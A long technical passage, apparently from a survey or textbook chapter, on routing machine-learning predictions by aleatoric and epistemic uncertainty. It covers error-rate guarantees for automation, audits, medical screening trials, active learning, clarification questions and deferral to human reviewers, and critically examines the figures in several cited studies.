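Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the type of uncertainty can be used to identify which of the concept predictions behind the model's final prediction are worth correcting. They replaced the most uncertain concept predictions with the dataset's labels and measured the gain in accuracy. They ran the test on CEBaB and on SST-2, a sentiment dataset whose concept labels came from a language model.

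| Dataset | Gain from correcting high-epistemic concepts | Gain from correcting high-aleatoric concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.1 points | 19.1 points |
| CEBaB | 6.4 points | 18.7 points |
| Mean | 4.3 points | 18.9 points |

They argue that annotators disagree most about the concepts that most affect the verdict, while the model's uncertainty is often about rare patterns that have little effect on it. When the annotation budget is small, they advise correcting concepts with high aleatoric uncertainty first.

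The SST-2 figure can't be right as stated. Every version of Mukherjee and colleagues' system was at least 88.6% accurate on that dataset, so no correction could add more than 11.4 points. Their description doesn't fit CEBaB either, because they describe replacing the top five concepts and CEBaB has only four. Replacing all four would give the same result whichever score ranked them. They also describe a third strategy, choosing concepts at random, but their results tables omit it, so the gains have no baseline. The CEBaB result also comes from a single run.

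Even if the gap on CEBaB is real, it may have a simpler cause. High-aleatoric concepts there are mostly aspects that the review never mentions. If a review doesn't mention the noise level, for example, the model still has to output a probability for it, and that guess affects the predicted sentiment. Replacing the guess with the correct label may remove an error that anyone could spot by reading the review.

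The experiment also assumes a perfect corrector, because it inserts the dataset's label, which for a contested concept is the majority's view. A real reviewer would sometimes side with the minority, most often on ambiguous concepts. Even setting aside the problems with the numbers, the 18.9 points are therefore an upper estimate of what human correction would achieve.

### Four groups of factual questions

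The companion paper by Mukherjee and colleagues repeats the sorting on the MAQA* questions, where the measure of ambiguity doesn't depend on annotators. It comes from how often each valid answer appears alongside the question's keywords in large collections of text. The paper compares semantic entropy, whose two scores were highly correlated, with the system that has separate outputs:

| Group | Semantic entropy: questions | Semantic entropy: accuracy | Separate outputs: questions | Separate outputs: accuracy |
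|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-low | 198 | 78% | 119 | 76% |
| High-epistemic | 52 | 61% | 136 | 66% |
| High-aleatoric | 53 | 79% | 127 | 83% |
| High-high | 197 | 55% | 118 | 60% |

Separation barely changed the difference in accuracy between the groups. The high-aleatoric group was 18 points more accurate than the high-epistemic group with semantic entropy and 17 points more accurate with separate outputs. Mukherjee and colleagues present the more even groups as a benefit, because each response then has enough cases to matter. But evenness alone is weak evidence, since random scores would also produce it, and the difference in accuracy is more informative.

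Separation made the groups more even, but there is no evidence that it made the low-low group safer to automate. The separated system would answer 79 fewer questions by itself, and 76% of its automated answers would be correct, compared with 78% for the other system. With groups this small, the sampling error of that difference is about five points, so the two systems may well be equally accurate on the questions they automate.

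With separate outputs, the high-aleatoric group was again the most accurate, as it was for the restaurant reviews, and the low-low group came second. Automating both would cover 246 questions at about 80% accuracy, compared with 119 at 76% for the low-low group alone. The ambiguity measure has nothing to do with "unknown" labels, so those labels can't be the whole reason why high aleatoric scores accompany correct answers. One possible reason is that a question with several valid answers gives the model more ways to be right, though this depends on how the experiment scored answers.

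These numbers also need some caution, because the groups add up to 500 questions but the dataset has 468. They imply overall accuracies of 67% for semantic entropy and 71% for separate outputs, but the accuracies in the paper's main results are 62.4% and 63.5%. The sorting may have used a different sample or run.

### Responses that neither paper tried

Both papers assign a response to each group, but neither reports carrying out the two most expensive responses, human review and collecting more data. The restaurant-review paper presents its responses as guidelines for deployment. Mukherjee and colleagues sampled 50 reviews from each group to look for patterns, and write that manual inspection confirmed that even experts struggle with cases high in both kinds of uncertainty. They don't report having people decide the high-aleatoric cases or retraining the model on examples collected for the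 high-epistemic group.

Mukherjee and colleagues came closest to testing data collection in the companion paper, where they trained the system on 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the restaurant reviews. As the share grew, the average size of the training updates to the epistemic head fell from 0.687 to 0.646. They interpret this as a sign that the head's uncertainty is reducible. They did not report whether the extra data corrected the predictions the system had placed in the high-epistemic group.

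## Automating the cases where both uncertainties are low

When a classifier is confident and its ensemble agrees, the four-way scheme accepts the answer and nobody reviews the case. The other three responses can all involve a person, such as a moderator or an annotator, who may notice a mistake. If an automatically accepted tag is wrong, it stays on the site unless a customer complains, and the site's operators never learn how many other accepted tags are wrong.

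Errors are common enough to matter even when both uncertainties are low. The restaurant-review classifier got 21.2% of these cases wrong, and even well-calibrated models make some confident errors. The 27-billion-parameter *GLiDE* model had an overall accuracy of 81.5% in one set of tests. A confidence threshold of 0.9 kept 56% of its answers, and 97.4% of those were right, but the kept answers still included about 8% of all its errors. With a threshold of 0.95, 72 in every 10,000 decisions were both confident and wrong.

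### How a model becomes confidently wrong

Distribution shift can put a wrong answer in the low-uncertainty group when an input loses information and the model's confidence doesn't fall accordingly. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model's median stated confidence was 0.9 when it received 15 to 18 still frames per video, and it was still 0.9 when it received only six.

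Ortiz concludes that the model doesn't recognise when it has too little evidence. The unchanged median only weakly supports this, because six frames were often enough. Accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 72.6%, and mean stated confidence fell by almost as much, from 0.83 to 0.80. A second experiment is more convincing. Ortiz took all six frames from one half of each video, which removed the decisive event for some questions, and measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3% with the first half and 78.7% with the second, while mean confidence stayed between 0.86 and 0.87.

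A model can also rely on a misleading cue. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from different hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from another, and a network could identify which system an image came from almost perfectly. A network trained on both could therefore do well partly by recognising the hospital system. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new images from the same two systems and 0.82 on images from a third. If a patient from the system where pneumonia was rare had the disease, every member of an ensemble might confidently predict "no pneumonia".

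Even models from different companies share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, so an ensemble of the best available models may provide less useful disagreement than expected.

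Labels can also be wrong in a consistent way. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that chose American patients for extra care (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). It predicted future health costs as a stand-in for medical need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against its own labels would not have revealed the problem.

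Finally, someone may alter an input on purpose. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for a person to notice. The network classified the original as a panda with 58% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99% confidence. They also found that such images often cause several separately trained models to give the same wrong answer, which would keep an ensemble's disagreement low.

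### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Uncertainty scores can't reveal these errors, but a builder can estimate how often they occur by checking the model's answers against correct labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 work on deep networks turned such checks into a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. On ImageNet, Ortiz notes, they reached an error rate of 2% while answering 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the model's top five guesses. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a current version for language models that works with any uncertainty score:

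1. Choose a target error rate α for the automated cases, and a probability δ of missing it that the organisation can accept.
2. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. Collect held-out cases of the kind the system will receive, with correct labels. For each threshold, count the n cases it would automate and the k errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, with a confidence level of 1 − δ/K.
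5. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than α. If none passes, automate nothing.

For the fourth step, Dong and Shinnou recommend the Clopper–Pearson bound when few cases pass the threshold. For k below n, it is the error rate p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ/K, summing over i from 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate is p. A higher rate would make that outcome less likely.

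Suppose the review site's team wants to be 95% confident that at most 5% of its automated tags are wrong. The team labels 2,000 held-out reviews and tries five thresholds, so the error bound for each threshold needs 99% confidence. The counts below are invented.

| Minimum confidence | Reviews automated | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 9 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
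| 0.90 | 900 | 22 | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| 0.85 | 1,150 | 37 | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| 0.80 | 1,350 | 61 | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 1,500 | 84 | 5.6% | 7.1% |

The site should set the threshold at 0.85 and automate 57.5% of its reviews. It would have chosen 0.80 and automated 67.5% if it had gone by the observed error rates, but the true error rate at that threshold could be as high as 6.0%.

Dividing δ by K matters because a builder who tries many thresholds is likely to find one that looks safe by luck. The pseudocode in Dong and Shinnou's paper omits this step and treats every observed score as a candidate threshold, so a builder who copies it loses their theorem's guarantee.

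The same argument applies to a system with separate thresholds for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If each threshold has five possible settings, there are 25 pairs, so the builder calculates each pair's bound with δ/25 and chooses the passing pair that automates the most cases.

Guaranteeing a maximum error rate can require many labels. Ortiz tried 25 thresholds on the 300 video questions, and none would have met a 10% target with 95% confidence. At a threshold of 0.71, the model got 18 of 191 answers wrong, an error rate of 9.4%, but the 95% upper bound would be 13.7% even if Ortiz had tested no other threshold. At 0.92, the model got only one of 52 answers wrong, but the bound is about 15% after correcting for the 25 thresholds.

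Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, limits expected loss instead. The site could use it to limit the share of *all* reviews that it both automates and gets wrong. This share never falls as the threshold loosens, so the method needs no correction for the number of thresholds tried. The site would choose the loosest threshold at which (k + 1)/(N + 1) is no higher than the target, where N is the total number of held-out cases. With a target of 2%, it would again choose 0.85, since 38/2,001 is 1.9%, while 0.80 gives 3.1%. The guarantee holds only on average over possible held-out samples, so the site gets no stated confidence that its own threshold meets the target.

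### When the average hides the errors

Both guarantees concern the average over cases like those in the held-out sample. The video results show how much an average can hide. Ortiz used 100 questions of each of three types, and these are the counts at a threshold of 0.71:

| Question type | Answered, all frames | Wrong | Answered, six frames | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (why or how) | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
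| Temporal (order of events) | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| Descriptive (what, who or where) | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |
| All | 191 | 18 | 161 | 15 |

With all the frames, the average error rate was 9.4%, but it was 17% on temporal questions and 5% on causal ones. With six frames, the average was almost the same, at 9.3%, even though errors on descriptive questions rose from six to 11. The model had become more selective about causal and temporal questions but answered as many descriptive questions as before. The increase in errors could be chance, but monitoring only the average would not have revealed it.

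A small subgroup can have a much higher error rate than the average. If 2% of the automated reviews are in an unfamiliar dialect and the model gets every one wrong, they add only two percentage points to the overall error rate, and the site may still meet its 5% target. To protect such a group, the site has to apply the procedure to it separately, with enough labels from that group.

The guarantee also assumes that held-out and future cases come from the same distribution. A change in how common a condition is can break this assumption even if the software detects the condition as well as before. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, discusses software that found three of the four collapsed lungs in a sample of 346 emergency chest X-rays. About 99.7% of its negative results were correct, mostly because the condition was rare. If 20%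 of patients had a collapsed lung and the software still missed a quarter of them, at least 5.9% of its negative results would be wrong.

### Auditing automated cases

Moderators and annotators label the difficult reviews they receive, so the site learns how well the model does on those. A permanent audit supplies labels for automated reviews, which would otherwise have none. Each day, the system picks some automated reviews at random, whatever their scores, and sends them to a person.

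The arithmetic is simple when the audit finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3/n. After 300 checks without an error, the site can conclude that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the site needs about 3,000 checks without an error. Any errors raise the bound:

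| Errors found | 95% upper bound, 300 checks | 95% upper bound, 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 0.56% |

An audit that finds no errors in 300 cases is weak evidence for a very low error rate. If the true rate were 0.5%, the audit would still find no errors 22% of the time. The evidence is even weaker for small groups. A subgroup that makes up 2% of automated cases would contribute about six of the 300 checks, and six correct answers only show that its error rate is below 39%. The site can draw extra random samples from groups it worries about, as long as it weights them correctly when estimating the overall error rate.

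A site that receives 10,000 reviews a day and automates 5,750 of them could check 20 of those a day. It would reach 300 checks in 15 days and 3,000 in five months. A one-off audit costs less, but its result applies only to the model and reviews of that period. A permanent audit still detects problems slowly, because a problem that began yesterday affects only the latest 20 checks. Ortiz recommends tracking the inputs directly, for instance by counting the frames in each video, because the share of cases a model answers may barely change when the evidence gets worse. A review site could track the language, length and source of its reviews.

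Auditors' mistakes can make a model look less accurate than it is. If auditors are wrong on 1% of cases, 3,000 checks of a perfect model will produce about 30 apparent errors, so a second person should examine every disagreement. Auditors should also decide before they see the model's answer, since people tend to go along with an answer they've been shown. They also need a standard that doesn't come from the training labels, because an auditor who checked the health-care software against recorded costs would have repeated its mistake.

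### Medical images that no radiologist reads

Software already reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. Oxipit's ChestLink identifies normal X-rays and signs off the reports automatically, according to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. It holds a Class IIb certificate under the European Union's CE system for medical devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes its use in check-ups at a clinic in Kaunas that takes 110,000 chest X-rays a year.

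For *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a different product at five British hospital sites in a silent trial, in which the results did not affect patients' care. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* examines whether British hospitals could adopt autonomous reporting. It lists three obstacles: radiation law, data-protection law and the lack of a framework for deciding who is accountable for an error.

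More detailed error rates are available for breast screening. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises the AITIC trial, which Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The trial covered 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain. Transpara software scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, exams scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Every exam also had the standard reading by two radiologists without AI, so no patient depended on the software alone.

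| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 (63.6%) |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers that the other strategy missed | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found significantly more cancers, but its recall rate rose by more than the trial's preset margin. Of the 19,917 exams that the software cleared, 11 (0.055%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.09%) showed cancers that the standard process found. This error rate looks better than it is because cancer is rare. Calling all 31,301 exams normal would have missed all 252 known cancers and still been wrong only 0.8% of the time. The share of known cancers that the software cleared, 4.4%, is more informative.

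*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The AI strategy also missed 13 cancers in exams that radiologists did read, so the fair comparison is 24 to 54. The gain came entirely from the exams that radiologists read with AI support, because clearing exams without a reader saved work but couldn't find more cancers.

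A single threshold also gave different observed error rates for the two types of exam. Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis exams, which build a layered image of the breast. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the workload reduction for each type of exam. Based on those figures, the software missed a known cancer in about 0.10% of the tomosynthesis exams it cleared and 0.02% of the ordinary mammograms it cleared. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were so few cancers, and the gap may exist because radiologists found more of the subtle cancers in tomosynthesis images.

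The trial could not count the cancers that both strategies missed, some of which appear between screening rounds as "interval cancers". The Swedish MASAI trial provides stronger evidence on interval cancers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. HealthDay (2026) reports interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. But according to ecancer, one radiologist still read each low-risk exam in the AI group, so the trial doesn't show what happens when no radiologist reads those exams.

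ScreenPoint Medical states that autonomous use of Transpara has neither American clearance nor CE certification. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received a CE mark for software that closes a breast screening case on its own. In *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, Constantin (2026) calls this the first such clearance in the world. The Class IIb certificate covers organised screening of the general population, not patients with symptoms. Constantin points out that Vara's best-known study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested a different mode. Radiologists still read the exams in that study, so it can't be used to estimate the error rate for exams that no one reads.

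Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt autonomous reading immediately. It credits the certificate to a monitoring system that tracks changes in mammography equipment, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates at each site. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to full reading by radiologists.

Those signals could reveal a sudden change, but they don't directly measure how many cancers are among the cleared exams. Re-reading a random sample would measure this for cancers that a radiologist can see, but the sample must be large. To show that fewer than 0.1% of its cleared exams contain a visible cancer, a programme would need to re-read about 3,000 without finding one. At the rate in the Córdoba trial, 3,000 cleared exams would contain one or two such cancers on average, and the programme would have only a 19% chance of finding none. It would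 probably have to re-read several thousand more, and follow the women until their next screening to count the interval cancers.

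## Collecting data when the model lacks knowledge

In the four-way scheme, the response to high epistemic uncertainty is to collect training data. Collecting data can mean three activities, and which one helps depends on what is missing.

| What to collect | Example | Uncertainty it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| More labelled cases from the usual source | 500 more reviews from the site's daily stream | Epistemic, for inputs that the usual source covers |
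| Labelled cases from a source that training never covered | Reviews in a dialect missing from the training set | Epistemic, where the usual source has nothing to offer |
| Another measurement of the present case | A repeat scan, or a question to the reviewer | Aleatoric, for that case |

New labelled cases help only after the model is retrained, so today's case still needs an interim action. Another measurement can settle today's case only if it adds information the first one lacked. Repeating a scan helps if the patient moved during the first one, but not if the tumour is too small for that scanner to detect. The model must also be able to use the result. A classifier trained only on text can't use a star rating, so the builder would first have to add ratings to the training set and retrain.

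### Choosing which cases to label

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced the best-known rule for choosing cases to label, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It selects the input whose label should give the most information about the model's parameters. When an ensemble represents the plausible parameter settings, the score is the epistemic part of the entropy decomposition, so a case scores high only when the members are fairly sure of their answers and contradict each other. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applies BALD to classifying galaxies, calls this "confident disagreement".

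The two five-model ensembles from the introduction have the same total uncertainty, so a site that used this measure to choose reviews for labelling would rank their reviews equally. BALD ranks the review on which the models disagree higher. If readers really would split 60–40 on the other review, the label the site paid for would record one reader's opinion, and the next reader might disagree. The retrained model would be as unsure as before, so the site would select similar reviews in the next round and spend more of its budget on them.

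BALD is designed for retraining after every label. *BatchBALD* (2019) points out that this is too slow for deep networks, so builders usually label the highest-scoring cases in batches. Cases in a batch may duplicate each other. Suppose two equally plausible models give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 that a review belongs to the same class. Labeling the review is expected to provide 0.637 nats of information about which model is right, out of a possible 0.693 (log 2). A label for a nearly identical review can then add no more than 0.056, although its BALD score is also 0.637.

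BALD also ignores which inputs the model will have to make predictions for, as *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) explains. A site using BALD that had stopped publishing hotel reviews might still buy labels for them because those labels would reveal a lot about the model's parameters.

### Whether choosing by epistemic uncertainty works

The strongest evidence for using epistemic uncertainty to choose which examples to label comes from an artificial setting. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained image generators whose output has exactly known label probabilities, so they could calculate a classifier's true epistemic uncertainty. On small images in ImageNet's classes, choosing examples by this uncertainty improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing them by entropy, with the same number of labels. It also reached the same mid-range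 performance with 47.8% fewer labels.

A builder can only estimate uncertainty, and with estimates the advantage often disappears. The *probly* benchmark started with 1,000 labelled examples and added 1,000 per round. On two tabular datasets, most uncertainty methods did no better than an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples. The best strategy was margin sampling, which picks the cases where the two most likely labels are closest in probability. Selecting examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than selecting them by epistemic uncertainty on the tabular data, and at least as well on CIFAR-10, possibly because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where labels help a model place that boundary.

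Poor estimates can't be the whole explanation. Paplhám and colleagues used images with many human labels each, so they could calculate the true reducible loss and use it to choose images. On most of their image classification datasets, this method did about as well as random choice or worse. Its median result was 4% below random when each training image had a single label. The method beat random choice on a dataset of faces labelled by age. Standard scores such as entropy generally worked better than the method on both kinds of data.

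The classification results conflict with those of Khorasani and colleagues, because both teams measured the gap between the true label shares and the model's prediction in the same way. But a large gap on one image doesn't show how much its label would improve the retrained model on all the other images. Measuring that improvement directly would require retraining the model once for each possible label of each candidate. With 10,000 candidate reviews and two labels, choosing one review would require retraining the model 20,000 times.

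*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that active learning gained most from disagreement about which label is most likely. Suppose two models give one review a 55% and a 95% chance of being positive, and give another review 40% and 60%. BALD scores the first review higher (0.119 against 0.020), even though the models choose different labels only for the second.

*Decoupled PFNs* (2026), which tested models that predict quantities, found that choosing cases by epistemic uncertainty helped most when the data was noisy. However, *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) found that choosing only by epistemic uncertainty left too few noisy examples for the model to learn how much noise to expect. A router needs to estimate noise as well as epistemic uncertainty, so it would be sensible to spend part of the labelling budget on randomly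 chosen cases. These cases also show whether the selection rule is worth using.

### When more of the usual data can't help

Even with a perfect epistemic score, a builder would not know where to look for data. Young proves this with an example in which every training case lies in region 0 and the model must predict a case in region 1. Labels in region 0 are fair coin flips, while every label in region 1 equals a single hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model cannot learn the bit from region 0, however many cases it sees there.

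The uncertainty about the region 1 case starts at log 2, or 0.693. All of it is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit could predict the label with certainty. The flips in region 0 don't depend on the bit, so after a million of them the epistemic uncertainty is still 0.693. A single label from region 1 reveals the bit and reduces the uncertainty to zero.

The example breaks the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with more training data. Young replaces the two-part division with three parts:

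- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden facts.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the usual source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source.

The result also holds when 10% of the labels in region 1 are wrong. The epistemic uncertainty then starts at 0.368, and no amount of data from region 0 changes it. Ten labels from region 1 reduce it to at most 0.006 on average.

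A real stream of cases may occasionally include the missing region, but Young shows that the number of ordinary labels needed grows in inverse proportion to the region's share. If one review in 10,000 comes from region 1, a site that labels 10,000 random reviews has a 37% chance of getting none from that region.

So a builder can't tell from a high epistemic score which data to collect. Reviews that praise the food and criticise the service may be rare in the training set but common enough among the reviews the site receives each day for it to find more. Reviews in a dialect whose speakers use another site could have the same score, but the site would have to look for them elsewhere.

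More data can raise epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two coins are hidden under separate cups. Seeing the first would reveal nothing about the second, so uncertainty about the second counts as aleatoric. If someone then says that the coins match, seeing the first would also reveal the second. The second coin's chance of heads is still 50%, but the uncertainty is now entirely epistemic. A higher epistemic score after collecting data therefore doesn't prove that the data was useless.

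### Trying a small batch first

A small trial can show whether a source of data helps before the builder pays for a large amount. For the review site, it could work like this:

1. Define the kind of case by its content, such as "praises the food and criticises the service", rather than by its score. Cases picked for extreme scores tend to score lower when measured again, even if the model has learned nothing.
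2. Collect 400 such reviews and get several labels for a few dozen of them. If readers split on most of these, stop, because more labels won't settle them.
3. Set aside 200 reviews at random. Add the other 200 to the training set and retrain.
4. Retrain a second copy with 200 ordinary reviews instead. If it improves as much, the site doesn't need a special source.
5. Compare the old and new models' errors and epistemic scores on the 200 reviews set aside.

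Suppose the old model gets 86 of those 200 reviews wrong, matching the 43% error rate of the high-epistemic group in the restaurant experiment. The new model corrects 40 of these errors and makes 14 new ones, leaving 60. If retraining had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time. With only 50 reviews set aside, a similar improvement might mean 10 corrections and 4 new errors, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 18% of the time.

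| Errors | Epistemic score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | Fell | The batch supplied some of the missing knowledge |
| Fell | Did not fall | The batch helped, but the score doesn't track the improvement |
| Did not fall | Fell | The ensemble members now agree on the same wrong answers |
| Did not fall | Did not fall | The batch was too small or from the wrong source, or labels can't settle these cases |

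The decision to keep collecting data should depend on the model's errors, because an ensemble's members can stop disagreeing while they still lack knowledge. Young also gives a formal test for models whose true epistemic uncertainty can be computed. If that uncertainty falls significantly after adding data from the usual source, the test shows that this source can help. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the uncertainty may be falling too slowly to detect.

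### Delays, missing outcomes and other costs

The site incurs the cost of its interim action every day until it has collected labels and retrained the model. If 100 reviews a day have high epistemic uncertainty for 90 days, leaving them untagged at 0.30 each costs 2,700, and sending them to a moderator at 0.08 each costs 720. In medicine, patients bear the consequences of the delay.

Some labels exist only if someone acted on the case. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their method for evaluating models under it relies on some human decision-makers being more lenient than others and so revealing more outcomes.

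*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains how a lender can use the outcomes it has to find a range for a model's default rate. Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applications and a model would approve 700. The officers approved 550 of those 700, and 40 of those 550 borrowers defaulted. The other 150 applicants got no loan, so there is no outcome for them. The default rate among the model's 700 approvals could be from 5.7%, if all 150 would have repaid, to 27.1%, if none would have. A randomised trial in which two groups of officers follow different rules can narrow the range, because each group approves some applicants whom the other would reject.

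A router can make this problem permanent. If a lender rejects every applicant its model finds unfamiliar, it never observes whether such people repay, and the data it normally collects will always come from region 0. Approving a small random share of these applicants would supply the missing outcomes. A lender may accept a few more defaults to get this data, though borrowers who can't repay are harmed too. Releasing defendants at random to improve a model would be much harder to justify. The review site doesn't have this problem, because a moderator can label a review whether or not the site tagged it.

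Collecting data can also burden the people the data describes. Unfamiliar cases often come from groups with few records in the training set, so filling the gap means asking those groups for more data. Members of a small group are easier to identify from their records.

Extra medical tests can expose patients to radiation and cause anxiety and false alarms. A repeat scan is worth having only if it could change the decision. If errors are weighted as in the earlier cancer-screening example, the system should report cancer whenever its probability is above 50%. A patient whose probability is 90% therefore gains nothing from a second scan that could lower it only to 70%. If the main purpose of a scan is to improve the model, the patient should know that and be free to refuse.

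Finally, retraining invalidates the thresholds set for the old model. The review site chose its confidence threshold by counting the old model's errors on held-out reviews. The new model will give different confidences, so the site has to set aside some of the labels it buys and repeat the test on reviews not used for training. Thresholds on the epistemic score need the same check. If retraining lowers every score, a fixed threshold will stop sending some reviews to moderators even if the model still gets them wrong.

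### Looking up facts or asking the user

A language model can often get missing information during a conversation, without retraining. Kirchhof and colleagues distinguish between retrieving documents when the model lacks knowledge and asking the user a question when the request is underspecified. Uncertainty about an ambiguous request appears irreducible if the model must answer at once, but becomes reducible if it can ask. Uncertainty that appeared reducible can also turn out to be irreducible when a search fails to resolve the ambiguity.

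Lin, Lan and colleagues explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) that confusing missing knowledge with an unclear request wastes effort, because searching documents can't reveal what a user meant, and users may not know the facts the model lacks. They describe a rule from Deng and colleagues that picks the question expected to reveal the most about the user's intention, and asks it only if the information gained outweighs the disruption to the user. The calculation is the same as BALD's, with the user's intention in place of the model's parameters. For example, if a customer wants a "later" flight and four are equally likely to suit, a question that splits them into two pairs provides 0.693 nats of information. A question about seat preference provides none if the answer doesn't help identify which flight the customer wants.

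Older models were poor at telling which kind of information was missing. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 650 questions that models failed for one of three reasons: missing documents, an ambiguous question or limited reasoning ability. The best of six models from 2024 or earlier identified the reason 55% of the time, and GPT-4o 49%. Always answering "ambiguous" would have been right about 38% of the time. Llama-3-70B came close to always giving that answer, recognising 97% of the ambiguous questions but only 12% of those with missing documents. In one example, a user asks for the best yoga class in New York and the system retrieves documents about London. A model might then ask whether the user meant London, when it should search again.

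Liu and colleagues propose having the model write a follow-up question and then checking what kind of answer that question has. If the answer is a single objective fact, the system retrieves it. If several answers would fit, the system asks the user. If the follow-up makes no sense or only rephrases the original question, the model probably hasn't understood the problem and should reason through it step by step.

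Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a simpler method that needs only a prompt. At each step, the agent gives one score for how incomplete the request is and another for its confidence in the next action. It asks the user when the first score reaches 0.5. In household tasks where half the requests lacked a detail, this raised the average F1 score for asking from about 0.39 to 0.68 across five models, compared with a single confidence score. (F1 is high only if the agent asks when it should and seldom asks when it needn't.)

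Using two scores led to better questions but not to more completed tasks overall. Average success across five benchmarks was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the single score. Matsnev suggests that the extra assessment takes up reasoning that the agent needs for the task itself, though chance may explain part of this small difference. The method also worked unevenly. In the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification for only about one in ten incomplete requests.

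## Sending cases to human review

A user can explain what a request meant, but usually can't read an X-ray or apply a site's tagging policy. Those decisions need a reviewer, who costs money and also makes mistakes. When the uncertainty score is high, the model may be wrong, but a reviewer won't necessarily do better.

### When a person is worth asking

*Predict Responsibly* named this problem learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the best rule, when only errors count, is:

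defer when P(person is right) ≥ P(model is right)

Both probabilities are for the case at hand, not averages over all cases. If asking the person has a fee, their advantage must exceed it. This is the earlier choice between predicting and deferring, except that the reviewer, unlike the oracle, can be wrong.

The table uses the same costs as before: 1 for a wrong tag, 0.05 for a moderator's time and 0.30 for leaving a review untagged. The accuracies are invented.

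| Kind of review | Model right | Moderator right | Cost of predicting | Cost of deferring | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar dialect | 55% | 95% | 0.45 | 0.10 | Defer |
| Possible sarcasm, no context | 55% | 52% | 0.45 | 0.53 | Abstain |
| Reference to local news | 85% | 97% | 0.15 | 0.08 | Defer |

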